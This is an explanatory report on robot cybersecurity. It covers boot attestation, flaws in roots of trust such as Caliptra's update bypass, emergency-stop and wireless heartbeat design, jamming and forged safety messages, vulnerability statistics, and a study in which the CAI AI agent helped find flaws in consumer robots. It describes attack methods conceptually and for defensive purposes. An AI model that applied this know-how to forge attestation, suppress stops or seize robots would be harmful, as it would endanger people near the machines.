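The bootloader also has to be measured, and the root of trust does this. It is a small piece of hardware and permanent code that the rest of the system relies on and that nothing else on the robot checks.

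### From the robot to the checker

RFC 9334, an attestation architecture that the IETF published in 2023, names the parties. The robot is the attester, the checker is the verifier, and the fleet server, which acts on the result, is the relying party. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the key that signs the record, and a reference value provider, usually whoever releases the software, supplies the approved measurements.

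A check might go like this:

1. The checker sends robot 17 a fresh random number.
2. The robot's root of trust signs the register's value together with that number, using a key that never leaves the hardware.
3. The checker verifies the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the log with the approved values.
4. It sends the result to the fleet server, which decides whether robot 17 gets any work.

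Without the random number, an altered robot could replay a report it had recorded the day before. The checker also has to know which key belongs to which robot. Otherwise robot 17 could forward the challenge to robot 18, which is unaltered, and return robot 18's answer as its own.

The list of approved values needs constant updating. If the bootloader, operating system and navigation software each have four approved versions, the final register can hold any of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 legitimate values. A checker that reads the log needs only twelve approved measurements, one for each version, but someone still has to add new measurements before every release and remove old ones once they are unsafe.

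### What a correct report leaves out

A correct report means that the robot loaded approved software, but that software may itself be insecure. Yarbo's support tunnel was part of the official firmware, so every mower that had it would have passed the check.

The attestation report also covers only what the designers chose to measure. On the MiR100, the attacker altered the program of a separate safety controller. An attestation of the main computer would not have revealed this unless the safety controller had its own register or the main computer measured the controller's program. Changes to scanner settings, maps and learned models would also go undetected unless they were measured.

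A measurement taken at start-up also misses code that changes later. The UniBLEed attack on Unitree's G1 used a memory error to take over a running robot. An attack of this kind leaves the stored files unchanged, and the register still holds the values from start-up, so a report taken a minute later would correctly describe what the robot loaded but would not reveal the attack. A nightly restart helps because it clears anything that exists only in memory and produces a new record, but the attacker can use the same flaw again the next morning.

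Some researchers have tried to attest what a program does while it runs. ARI, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, is designed to do this for drones, robots and other autonomous machines. Its report should show that the control program followed a permitted path through its code and finished each step on time. Recording every step would slow the controller too much, so the developer divides the program into compartments and sets a policy for how closely to record each one. The team built a prototype, measured it on five platforms, and had 21 developers try it.

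Recording can make a robot's controller miss its deadlines. Suppose a balance controller runs 400 times a second, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds for each round, and its calculation normally takes 2 milliseconds. If recording adds 30%, the calculation takes 2.6 milliseconds and every round is late. A developer could record only the most exposed compartments, such as the code that reads network messages, but an attacker who gets in elsewhere would leave less evidence.

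Even a perfect record of the running program doesn't show whether its inputs are accurate. SROS 2, the security extension of ROS 2, authenticates programs, limits what they may send and encrypts their messages. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that this protection begins when a message enters the system and doesn't establish that the data match the robot's physical state. If an attacker blinds a laser scanner, its false readings will still be signed and encrypted.

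SROS 2 doesn't attest software either. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists the five parts of the underlying security standard: authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging. A program with a valid certificate may therefore join the robot's internal traffic whatever code it is running. A designer could close this gap by having the robot release the certificate's secret key only when the measurement register holds an approved value. Many security chips support this.

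Approved software will carry out a dangerous order if the sender has permission to give it, so an intruder with access to the fleet console can misuse the robots without altering their software. Feng and colleagues note that when robots take spoken or written instructions, even an instruction with no openly harmful words can lead to a hazardous movement. They want robots to check each proposed action against physical limits, with hardware safeguards as a backup. Attestation can support this design by showing that the program doing the checking is the approved one.

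### Checking a thousand robots

In 2015, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues described SEDA, the first attestation scheme for large groups of devices. The devices form a tree. Each one checks the devices directly below it, adds up their results and passes the total upwards, so the checker at the top handles only one report. The team implemented SEDA on two small embedded platforms and simulated much larger groups.

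The time a check takes depends mostly on the depth of the tree. If every robot checks two others, ten levels cover 1,023 robots. In SEDA's basic form, the combined report gives how many devices passed but not which ones, so an operator who learns that 999 of 1,000 robots passed still has to find the one that didn't.

SEDA also assumes that attackers change only software, which is a poor assumption for robots that often work unattended. Somebody who opens one robot and extracts its keys could make it report that every robot below it passed. Most warehouses probably don't need the tree, because the checker can query each robot directly over its existing connection to the fleet, and an ordinary server can verify thousands of signatures a second. SEDA makes more sense for cheap devices that can reach only their neighbours, such as a swarm of small robots underground.

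### Flaws in the root of trust

Everything so far depends on the root of trust being sound, but the root of trust is also made of code. Caliptra is an open root-of-trust design that chipmakers can build into their products. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, it is meant for chips in cloud data centres, so it is more likely to be in the servers that command a fleet than in the robots. Its flaws still illustrate a problem that any root of trust can have.

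Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published on 2 December 2026, examines ways to use language models to find errors that rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for. Claude, the company's model, read Caliptra's source code and found that the firmware update process could let the root of trust run firmware it had not verified. Caliptra's developers had fixed the flaw by the time the study came out, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

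The flaw is probably the one in NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), which dates from August. The record lists no finder, but it describes the same effect in the same process. During an update, Caliptra did not properly check where in memory the new firmware was, so an attacker could change genuine firmware after Caliptra verified it and before Caliptra loaded it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like the one in the RAVEN II surgical robot.

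The attestation report still contained the hash of the genuine firmware, so a checker would have approved a chip that was running something else.

The attack was hard to carry out because it required control of the firmware on another processor in the same chip. Caliptra's developers rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10 for severity, and OpenCVE (2026) records no known exploitation. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of the affected code as vulnerable and version 2.1.2 as fixed.

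That code is Caliptra's ROM, which no update can change after a chip is made, so the repair presumably protects only chips made with the new version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes the same problem in Apple's chips, where a start-up flaw will remain for as long as they are in use. An attacker needs physical access to the device to exploit it.

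A team at NVIDIA found a second Caliptra flaw, which let that other processor receive unverified firmware during an update without a restart. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) rates its severity at 7.2 and lists repaired versions. On a chip with both flaws, the second might have given an attacker the foothold needed to exploit the first.

An earlier audit of Caliptra, which NCC Group (2023) carried out for Microsoft over two months, covered only the code that existed at the time, and developers have added to it since. Language models may make it affordable to repeat such reviews with every version, though attackers can run the same kind of search. In Anthropic's tests on 21 known bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when it had only the source code and 20 when it also had the rule that the code was supposed to follow. A root of trust has unusually clear rules, such as never running firmware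 it hasn't verified, so its designers can benefit from writing them down.

The programs that start after the root of trust are larger and have more flaws. U-Boot is a bootloader used in routers, cameras and many other devices with small computer boards, probably including a lot of robots. The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices* (2026) reports that Binarly found six errors in how U-Boot reads a software file before checking its signature. Two could let a malicious file run its own code before the check. Most of the faulty code dates from 2013. An attacker first has to get the file onto the device, which usually takes physical access or administrator rights.

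U-Boot's developers accepted the repairs in June 2026, too late for the July release, and the next was due in October. Each manufacturer then has to build the new version into its own firmware and deliver it. The repair for a flaw in EDK II, the project behind most server firmware, could also take months to reach machines, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026). The flaw can defeat secure boot, and Google's AI found it independently, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

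The checker's own computer may be no better protected. Some cloud providers rent out virtual machines that AMD's processors shield from the provider, and a customer can use attestation to confirm the shielding. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, an attack that lets a dishonest provider change the machine's memory and forge the attestation report. A robot manufacturer that runs its checker on such a machine could be relying on a forged report that the machine is shielded.

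### The checker as a stop switch

If the fleet server halts every robot that fails the check, an intruder on the checker can halt all forty robots by reporting that they failed. Deleting one approved value halts every robot that runs that version. The manufacturer can cause the same problem by accident if it releases version 12 and forgets to add the new version's measurement to the list. The robots install the update overnight, restart, and fail the check in the morning. The warehouse then bears the full cost of a mass false stop, and its staff may spend hours looking for an attacker.

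An intruder can also add a value to the list so that robots running malicious software pass. This is the more dangerous change because it has no visible effect.

The manufacturer can protect the list as it protects its releases, with signatures from offline keys and a version number that only goes up. An intruder on the checker then can't add or delete values, but can still report false failures. To guard against this, the operator can run a second checker on a separate system. The robot's report and the list are both signed, so the second checker can repeat the comparison and should get the same result. If the fleet server halts a robot only when both checkers reject it, an intruder must control both to trigger a false halt. The drawback is that an altered robot keeps working whenever either checker is broken or controlled by an attacker.

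Halting is also only one possible response.

| Response to a failed check | If someone really altered the robot | If the checker is wrong or hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Ends the physical danger | The fleet stands still, perhaps across exits |
| Reduce speed | Collisions do less harm, but the robot can still spy or attack others over the network | Work continues slowly |
| Quarantine: no new orders, no contact with other robots | The robot can't spread the attack, but may keep driving | The fleet soon runs out of work |
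| Wait for a person to review it | The robot stays dangerous until someone decides | Little disruption, if the reviewer spots the error |

The first two responses work only if the altered software can't override them. The safety controller has to enforce the speed limit, because the attacker controls the motion computer and could make it ignore a command to slow down. The MiR250 Shelf Carrier already has such a limit for docking, 0.3 metres per second, which a designer could also apply after a failed check. At that speed, a robot that normally drives at 1.5 metres per second would take five times as long for each trip but would hit a person with a twenty-fifth of the energy.

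To quarantine a robot, the operator can block its certificate on the message broker. A healthy robot would finish the section of its route that the server had released and then wait, but an altered one might not, so quarantine also needs a speed limit or a halt. Before the robot goes back to work, someone should find out why its measurement changed. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-5818* similarly recommends investigating any change in the measurements of computers with the second Caliptra flaw, and attesting them again before returning them to service.

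False alarms make human review less reliable. Suppose 1,000 robots restart every day and 0.1% of them fail the check for harmless reasons, such as an interrupted update. That is one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If attackers alter one robot in that year, only one alarm in 366 is real, and reviewers who are used to approving failures may approve that one too. Operators at Petro Rabigh dismissed real alarms with less reason to.

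Automatic halting suits isolated failures, since a warehouse can easily spare one robot until someone has looked at it. When many robots fail the check at once, either the list is wrong, someone has broken into the checker, or an attacker has altered the fleet, and software can't easily tell which. A site with forty robots could let the checker halt two an hour automatically. Beyond that, the safety controllers would slow the remaining robots and a person would decide what to do. The review can be quick. If 38 logs contain the same unknown measurement, one call to the manufacturer may settle whether it belongs to a new release.

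Under this rule, an intruder on the checker can halt two robots an hour and slow the others, which disrupts work but doesn't close the warehouse. An attacker who has altered all 40 robots keeps 38 of them moving, at walking pace or less, until someone makes the decision. The fleet server has to keep the count of halts, because an intruder on the checker could raise a limit stored there.

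## Can a stop be built that a remote attacker can neither block nor trigger?

No remote attacker can block a stop button on the robot that cuts the motors' power through its own wiring. But engineers can't build a remote stop that an attacker can neither block nor trigger. If a robot stops whenever it loses the signal from its remote, someone with a radio jammer can stop it. If it keeps going without the signal, the jammer can prevent a real stop command from getting through.

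### Switches that work without software

The contact in an emergency stop button is normally closed, so a small current flows through it while the machine runs. Pressing the button interrupts the current, which stops the machine. A broken wire also stops the machine, rather than leaving it running with a dead button. According to switch manufacturer IDEC's guide *What is an emergency stop switch?*, the push of the hand must also force the contact apart if the metal has welded together. The push therefore can't be transmitted through a spring, which might break.

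Siemens' *Emergency stop with monitored start in Category 4 according to EN 954-1* (2005) describes the rest of such a circuit. When the current stops, a safety relay opens two contactors in the motor's supply, either of which can cut the power alone. Before a restart, the relay checks that the button has been released and that both contactors opened. The circuit needs no programming, so an attacker on the network has nothing to reprogram. The MiR100's button, by contrast, relied on a programmable safety controller.

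A three-position enabling switch protects someone who has to work within reach of a moving arm, for example to teach it a new task. The switch is usually part of the handheld pendant, and the arm moves only while the person holds the switch half-pressed. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains that letting go and gripping harder both stop the machine, because nobody can predict which a startled person will do. After a hard squeeze, the contact stays open while the hand relaxes, so the arm doesn't start again. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second during this kind of work.

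The switch's effect on power varies by manufacturer. On ABB's IRB 6620 arm, pressing it halfway turns the motors on, and either of the other positions turns them off, according to *Enabling device and hold-to-run functionality*. On Universal Robots' arms, releasing the switch stops the movement but leaves the arm powered and its brakes released, according to the company's *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions*. The controller then holds the arm still, so this stop depends on a working controller.

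Both kinds of switch need a person nearby. A worker who sees a robot misbehaving 20 metres away needs about 12 seconds to walk to that spot, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second will have gone about 25 metres further by then. The enabling switch does nothing in automatic mode, when nobody is holding it. A site with forty robots driving themselves around a warehouse may therefore want a stop that works from a distance.

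### When silence means stop

Instead of a current in a wire, a wireless deadman stop uses a heartbeat, a signal the remote sends many times a second while the operator holds its button. A timer on the robot cuts the power if the next heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, so the robot stops if the operator lets go or walks out of range, or if the remote's battery runs out.

The alternative is a robot that keeps moving until it receives a stop command. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) reports that in early tests, a robot of this kind drove out of range just before the stop command could reach it, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received. For the study itself, the team left the motors idle unless an operator was holding down a button.

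Jamming the radio can halt a robot with a deadman stop but can't keep it moving. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (Doebbert, Merli and colleagues, 2022) analyses attacks on a radio standard for factory sensors and switches. It rates jamming, flooding and replayed messages as threats to availability but not to safety, because the equipment goes into a safe state when valid messages stop arriving. It rates forged messages and stolen keys as threats to safety. The jamming rating assumes that a stopped machine is harmless, which is true of a warehouse robot on its brakes but not of a drone in flight.

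A jammer must be within radio range but needs no password or network access. *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (2026) found that aiming the interference at its target more than halved the power needed to disrupt a 5G link. Stronger jamming caused more messages to be lost and kept the industrial process halted for longer. *CoFacS* (2025) put a real 5G link into a simulated factory, and nothing got through once the jammer was on.

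Doebbert and colleagues conclude that no protocol design can prevent jamming, and recommend a separate listening device to detect it early. Early detection helps staff find the jammer, but it doesn't help the robot decide whether to stop, because the robot still can't detect whether the operator has let go of the button. An attacker may not need to jam the radio. Shah points out that blinding a vehicle's optical sensors could also force an emergency stop.

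### Checksums catch accidents but not forgeries

Factories already send stop signals over ordinary networks using safety protocols such as PROFIsafe. PROFINET University's *PROFIsafe Profile* lists the protocol's main checks. Each message must have the expected number, the right codename for its sender and receiver, and a correct checksum, and it must arrive before a timer runs out. If any check fails, the receiver treats the connection as failed.

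These checks work very well against faulty cables and electrical noise. PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* explains that the protocol may contribute at most one dangerous failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Its designers chose a checksum that meets this limit even if one bit in a hundred arrives wrong.

The calculation covers only random errors. As with the American train brakes, an attacker can give a false message a valid checksum. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) gives the standard way to estimate the risk that some other message passes for a safety message. The estimate assumes this happens by coincidence, with a default rate of one such message per device every 1,000 hours. An attacker could send a thousand in a second, with every field correct. Åkerberg and Björkman's *Exploring Network Security in PROFIsafe*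 (2009) showed that an attacker could change PROFIsafe's safety data without failing any of the protocol's checks.

A message authentication code closes this gap. The sender calculates it from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it by repeating the calculation with the same key. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code for a new message. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues built a portable stop button that uses a checksum to detect random errors, an authentication code to detect manipulation, and a counter to detect outdated messages (*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, 2024).

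An attacker could record an authenticated heartbeat and replay it after the operator had let go. If each heartbeat carries a higher number than the last, the robot can reject the recording. This numbering doesn't help without authentication. Bonaci and colleagues found that the RAVEN II surgical robot accepted whichever packet had the highest number, so an attacker only had to number packets ahead of the surgeon's.

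Numbering also lets the robot check the order of heartbeats but not their age. An attacker able to intercept the signal could delay each genuine heartbeat slightly more than the last, so that they still arrived in order and no gap was long enough to trigger the timer. The robot would then keep moving for some time after the operator let go. The robot can prevent this by sending the remote a fresh number to return, as in attestation, and setting a time limit for the reply.

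Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, examined how this protection affects delay and radio capacity. They connected a wireless safety device to an industrial controller and tested security levels based on a draft European standard, prEN 50742, over 10,000 message cycles per set-up. Cryptography added 0.36 milliseconds on the device's radio link. The safety protocol's two-way exchange added more, raising the average delay over a private 5G network from 15 to 27 milliseconds. Longer messages also reduced the number of devices one radio track could serve, from eight without safety fields to four with them and two once the messages carried authentication codes. A site that secures its heartbeats may therefore need more radio equipment.

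Authentication can itself create a way to cause false stops. Doebbert and colleagues calculate that an attacker with three tries has about a one in 1.4 billion chance of guessing a 32-bit code. To limit the number of tries, the receiver stops accepting messages from the device after repeated failures, until someone reconfigures it. An attacker could disable the device by sending a few messages with invalid codes at the right moments, without ever guessing the correct code.

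### How long should a robot wait?

Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second. When its timer runs out, it takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 0.2 metres while reacting and 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking. With a timeout of 0.5 seconds, it also travels 1 metre between the last heartbeat and the end of the timer, for a total of 2.2 metres. With a timeout of 0.1 seconds, the total is 1.4 metres.

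The shorter timeout makes false stops more likely. Suppose the remote sends a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds and each has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. A robot that stops after two consecutive losses will stop falsely about once every 10,000 heartbeats, or every 500 seconds.

| Consecutive losses before stopping | Timeout | Stopping distance | Average time between false stops, one robot | Average time between false stops, forty robots |
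|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 8 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 3 | 0.15 s | 1.5 m | 14 hours | 21 minutes |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 1.6 m | 58 days | 35 hours |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 16 years | 5 months |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 2.2 m | 160 billion years | 4 billion years |

On these figures, waiting for five losses instead of two adds 30 centimetres and almost eliminates false stops. Waiting for ten adds another half metre for little practical gain.

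The last two columns don't apply under jamming, because the losses are no longer independent. While it is on, the jammer blocks every heartbeat, so a robot expected to stop falsely once in 160 billion years does so after half a second. All the robots within the jammer's range stop together. A longer timeout helps only if the interference is shorter than the timeout.

Losses also cluster without an attacker, for example when a robot drives behind a steel shelf. The portable stop button that Beuster, Cammin and colleagues built took about half a second at best to switch from one base station to the next. At the weakest signal they considered usable, more than 99% of switches took less than a second. A robot with a timeout of 0.25 seconds would stop at every switch. They suggest fitting the button with two radios, so that one can connect before the other disconnects.

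A heartbeat that arrives too late also counts as lost, so the slowest messages matter more than the average. In the 2026 measurements by Beuster and colleagues, with the strongest protection they tested, messages took an average of 5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 6 and 31 over private 5G. But the slowest message took 77 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 59 over 5G, so a 65-millisecond limit would have caused false stops only on Wi-Fi. Neither network would have suited the handheld control panels described in *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018), where typical timeouts were below 30 milliseconds.

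A designer can also have the robot slow down before it stops. At 0.5 metres per second, the braking distance falls from 1 metre to about 6 centimetres, so a robot that slows after two lost heartbeats can safely wait longer before stopping completely. A jammer could still halt it, but brief interference would delay it only slightly.

### Two channels

Suppose one stop channel misses 1% of needed stops and stops falsely 1% of the time. Adding a second, independent channel with the same error rates can reduce either missed stops or false stops, depending on how the designer combines the two channels.

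| Arrangement | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the robot | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Suppose each of two channels has a 1% chance of missing a stop and a 1% chance of triggering a false one, and that their errors are independent. If either channel can stop the robot, the chance of a missed stop is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, because both must fail. The chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, because one error is enough. If both channels must agree to stop the robot, the chance of a missed stop is about 2% and the chance of a false stop is 0.01%. A third channel improves both figures but adds another device to buy and maintain.

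Siemens' two-contactor circuit uses the first arrangement, since either contactor can cut the power. Its safety calculation assumes that 10% of the contactors' failures have a common cause, such as heat or damp, and affect both. Applying that assumption to the example raises the share of missed stops from 0.01% to about 0.11%, because a shared failure defeats both channels in one of every thousand needed stops.

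If both channels use the same secret key, an attacker who steals it can forge messages on both. If both run through the same computer, an intruder on that computer can suppress real stops and send false ones, whichever arrangement the designer chose. Error rates that assume independent channels don't apply to either attack. A second channel protects against attackers only if it has its own key and processor. Preferably, it also uses a different radio band or a wire.

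Comparing the channels can reveal a fault in one of them. According to Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device*, the company's controller has two inputs for an enabling switch and lets them differ for at most one second. This can expose a stuck contact, but it does not protect against an attacker who controls the computer that makes the comparison.

In the warehouse, the two arrangements suit different stops. The robot's own button and scanners should each be able to stop it without approval from the network, because a missed stop could injure someone. A command to stop all forty robots could require agreement between two channels with separate keys, which makes it harder for an intruder to shut down the warehouse. If the fleet-wide command fails, a worker can still press the button on the nearest robot.

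Two radio links can make a deadman stop harder to jam. The rescue robot in *Athena* has more than one link to its remote stop, and one reliability test used only LoRa, a long-range radio technology. If a robot keeps moving while either of two links delivers heartbeats, an attacker has to jam both to halt it. But an attacker who steals the key to one link can keep the robot moving after the operator lets go. A designer who fears injuries more than delays should require heartbeats on both links and accept that jamming either one will stop the robot.

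### Machines that can't simply lose power

A walking robot may fall over if a stop cuts its power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guarded the open side of the cell. When it detected someone, a safety controller sent a stop command over Wi-Fi using the PROFIsafe protocol, and the robot came to a balanced standstill with its motors on.

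| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Signal reaches the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms |
| Radio carries the stop | 30–39 ms normally, 192 ms at most |
| Robot receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. The steps add up to that figure with the normal radio delay, but to almost 1.3 seconds with the 192-millisecond limit. The relevant safety standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers nearly 1.8 metres even in 1.1 seconds, and the cell measured only 3 by 1.5 metres.

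The robot's own movement takes up most of that time, and nobody can shorten it at will. If the stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put the foot down before it can stand still. Stopping too abruptly could make it fall.

The team also cut the radio connection in four ways, three times each. The robot stopped without falling in all twelve trials, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as one in five. By comparison, the two contactors in a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine have a calculated rate of one dangerous failure in about 690 million hours. Nobody has established such a rate for the G1's balancing software.

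The G1's stop is also more exposed to attack than a pair of contactors, because the program that receives it runs on the robot's ordinary onboard computer, alongside the balancing software. On the same model, Laflamme's Bluetooth attack took over the computer that controls movement. An intruder with that control could presumably make the robot ignore the stop. The only hardware defence left would then be to cut the power and let the robot fall. A designer could include such a cut-off as a last resort, for instance if the robot is still moving two seconds after the stop command. It would need to work independently of the onboard computer, and people would have to stay far enough away that the fall couldn't hurt them.

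Ding and colleagues describe another approach, in which a learned monitor continuously predicts whether the robot could still reach a balanced stop and triggers the stop before that becomes impossible. Such a monitor can reduce falls, but its predictions are probabilities learned from data, which don't provide the failure rate that certification requires.

No finished standard specifies how a balancing robot should stop. According to the proposal for a new one, published by the British standards body BSI, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft.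 National standards bodies still have to vote on a later draft before ISO can publish the standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. ISO plans a second part on installing these robots in workplaces.

ISO 25785-1 excludes drones and road vehicles, for which the same problem is worse. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power at 50 metres would hit the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 kilometres per hour. Designers therefore usually program drones to hover, land or fly home when they lose the radio signal. A jammer can trigger whichever response the designer chose. If the attacker can also falsify the drone's satellite position, a drone programmed to fly home may go somewhere else. A separate circuit that cuts the motors and releases a parachute could stop a drone that no longer obeys its software, but anyone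 able to trigger that circuit remotely could bring the drone down.

A car on a motorway can't simply cut its power either. At 108 kilometres per hour, braking gently at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 metres, and the car has to steer the whole way. Stopping in its lane may cause a collision, so it should keep driving until it reaches the hard shoulder or another safe place. A short heartbeat timeout would be dangerous because the car might stop in every tunnel where it lost its connection.

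A remote stop for a car therefore works better as an authenticated request to pull over, which the car carries out using its own sensors. Jamming the connection can then block a stop but not force one. An intruder on the driving computer can also make the car ignore the request. A stop button inside the car would avoid both problems only if it had its own circuit to the brakes, and someone would have to be in the car to press it.

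## How often are these weaknesses found, fixed and exploited?

Researchers keep finding serious flaws in the robots they test, and about half of the published flaws have a confirmed fix. Known malicious attacks on robots are much rarer. These figures are not measured rates, because they depend on who chose to test a robot, publish a flaw or report an attack.

### A new count of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

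| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,134 assessed | Open to attack over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth | 897 | 79.1% |
| All 1,134 assessed | Requires physical access | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 specific to robots | Open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 specific to robots | Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
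| 255 specific to robots | Could have serious physical effects | 81 | 31.8% |

The first two rows do not cover 229 of the records. These records probably describe flaws that an attacker can use only with an account or a program already on the machine, since that is the remaining category on the usual severity scale.

The most worrying flaws would be those that need no login, have no fix and could hurt someone, but the published totals aren't enough to count them. Of the 255 recorded robot flaws, 167 need no login and 128 have no confirmed fix, so at least 40 fall into both groups. The number that could also cause serious physical effects is somewhere between zero and 81.

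The community classified the records itself and stresses that the 81 are its own judgement, not proven attacks. VicOne, a security company that has robot makers among its customers according to The Robot Report, helped build the database. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but a description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names the researchers behind VicOne's own laboratory as the organisers of the community's robot hacking village. Under VicOne's disclosure policy, that laboratory also assigns CVE numbers, the public identifiers for flaws, in robotics. A company that sells robot security has an interest in flaws looking serious. That interest could most easily affect the judgement about physical effects, because someone has to imagine what the robot would do. Outsiders can more easily check whether a flaw requires a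 login.

The true share of robot flaws that have been fixed could be higher than half, because a manufacturer may change a permission on its own server and tell nobody. For AI software, 90% of the records had a confirmed fix, but much of that software is open source, so anyone can see a repair.

The share of repaired robots could be much lower, because a released fix protects only the robots that receive it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* measured this gap for websites after a serious flaw in PHP, a common web programming language, was repaired in October 2026. Within two days, 96% of sites whose hosting companies installed updates for them had the fix, compared with 13% of sites whose owners installed updates themselves. After two weeks, the share of owner-updated sites with the fix had risen to 23%. The rates may differ for robots,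 but some robot fixes also depend on the owner. DJI fixed its vacuums on its own servers, while owners of the older MiR robots have to change a password.

### The same flaws nine years apart

In 2017, IOActive examined software from six robot vendors: SoftBank Robotics, UBTECH Robotics, ROBOTIS, Universal Robots, Rethink Robotics and Asratec. It found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in home, business and industrial robots, including insecure communications, missing authentication, weak cryptography and memory errors.

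IOActive's April 2026 review, *From Skynet to AI Agents*, lists three weaknesses that persisted: network services that need no login, unencrypted communications and unsigned updates. Findings by others support this, including an administration interface without a login on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 in 2026. Memory errors also persist, and Laflamme used one against Unitree's G1.

However, the review's new findings come from three consumer robots, while the 2017 work also covered business and industrial machines. The review is good evidence that companies still sell robots without basic protections, but it doesn't show whether such robots have become more or less common.

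IOActive also sees little improvement in how manufacturers respond. In 2017, four of the six vendors answered its reports. Two of them promised fixes that never came, and one flaw took more than a year to repair. In 2026, Hypershell, which makes a motorised exoskeleton for hikers, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

Unitree may have become more responsive to reports of weaknesses. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company stopped answering Makris and Finisterre in July 2025. A year later, Laflamme praised its security team for responding quickly, and Modern Robotics reports that his findings on the G1 earned him $6,700 in rewards.

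### How much skill does an attacker still need?

The three robots in IOActive's review come from a March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*. The researchers gave CAI, an AI agent for security testing, only each robot's product name and access to the robot. CAI looked for ways to break in and tested them, guided by a human operator who intervened for safety when a test reached the manufacturer's cloud.

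| Robot | Flaws | Missing protections | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Maintenance access without a login; the same broker credentials on every mower | Read the fleet's telemetry and send commands to any connected mower |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | No authentication over Bluetooth; unsigned updates | Send motor commands while someone is wearing it |
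| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | No authentication over Bluetooth; unsigned updates | Switch off the suction while the robot hangs on a window |

Of the three robots, the mower gave the team access to the most machines. The credentials stored on one mower opened the message broker for the whole fleet, and the broker still had its default administrator password. The team counted 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could publish commands to any of them, but the paper doesn't describe anyone driving a customer's mower. The physical dangers of the other two robots are also partly inferred. The team tested motor commands on the window cleaner but didn't report dropping one from a window, and it had no working attack for two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws.

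Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that AI has removed the need for specialist knowledge. CAI needed about seven hours in total to help find the 38 flaws, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. But these times are approximate and don't come from a controlled comparison. Some of the flaws were also easy for an expert to find. A separate human-led team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that such work used to take months.

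The study also included no beginners. Its authors include experienced robot hackers, such as Laflamme and IOActive's Lucas Apa, who know when to redirect an AI agent that is making no progress. A proper test would give CAI to people without security experience and compare them with a similar group working without it. It would also need some robots with decent protection, because success against a device that accepts commands from anyone is little evidence that CAI would succeed against one that checks signatures.

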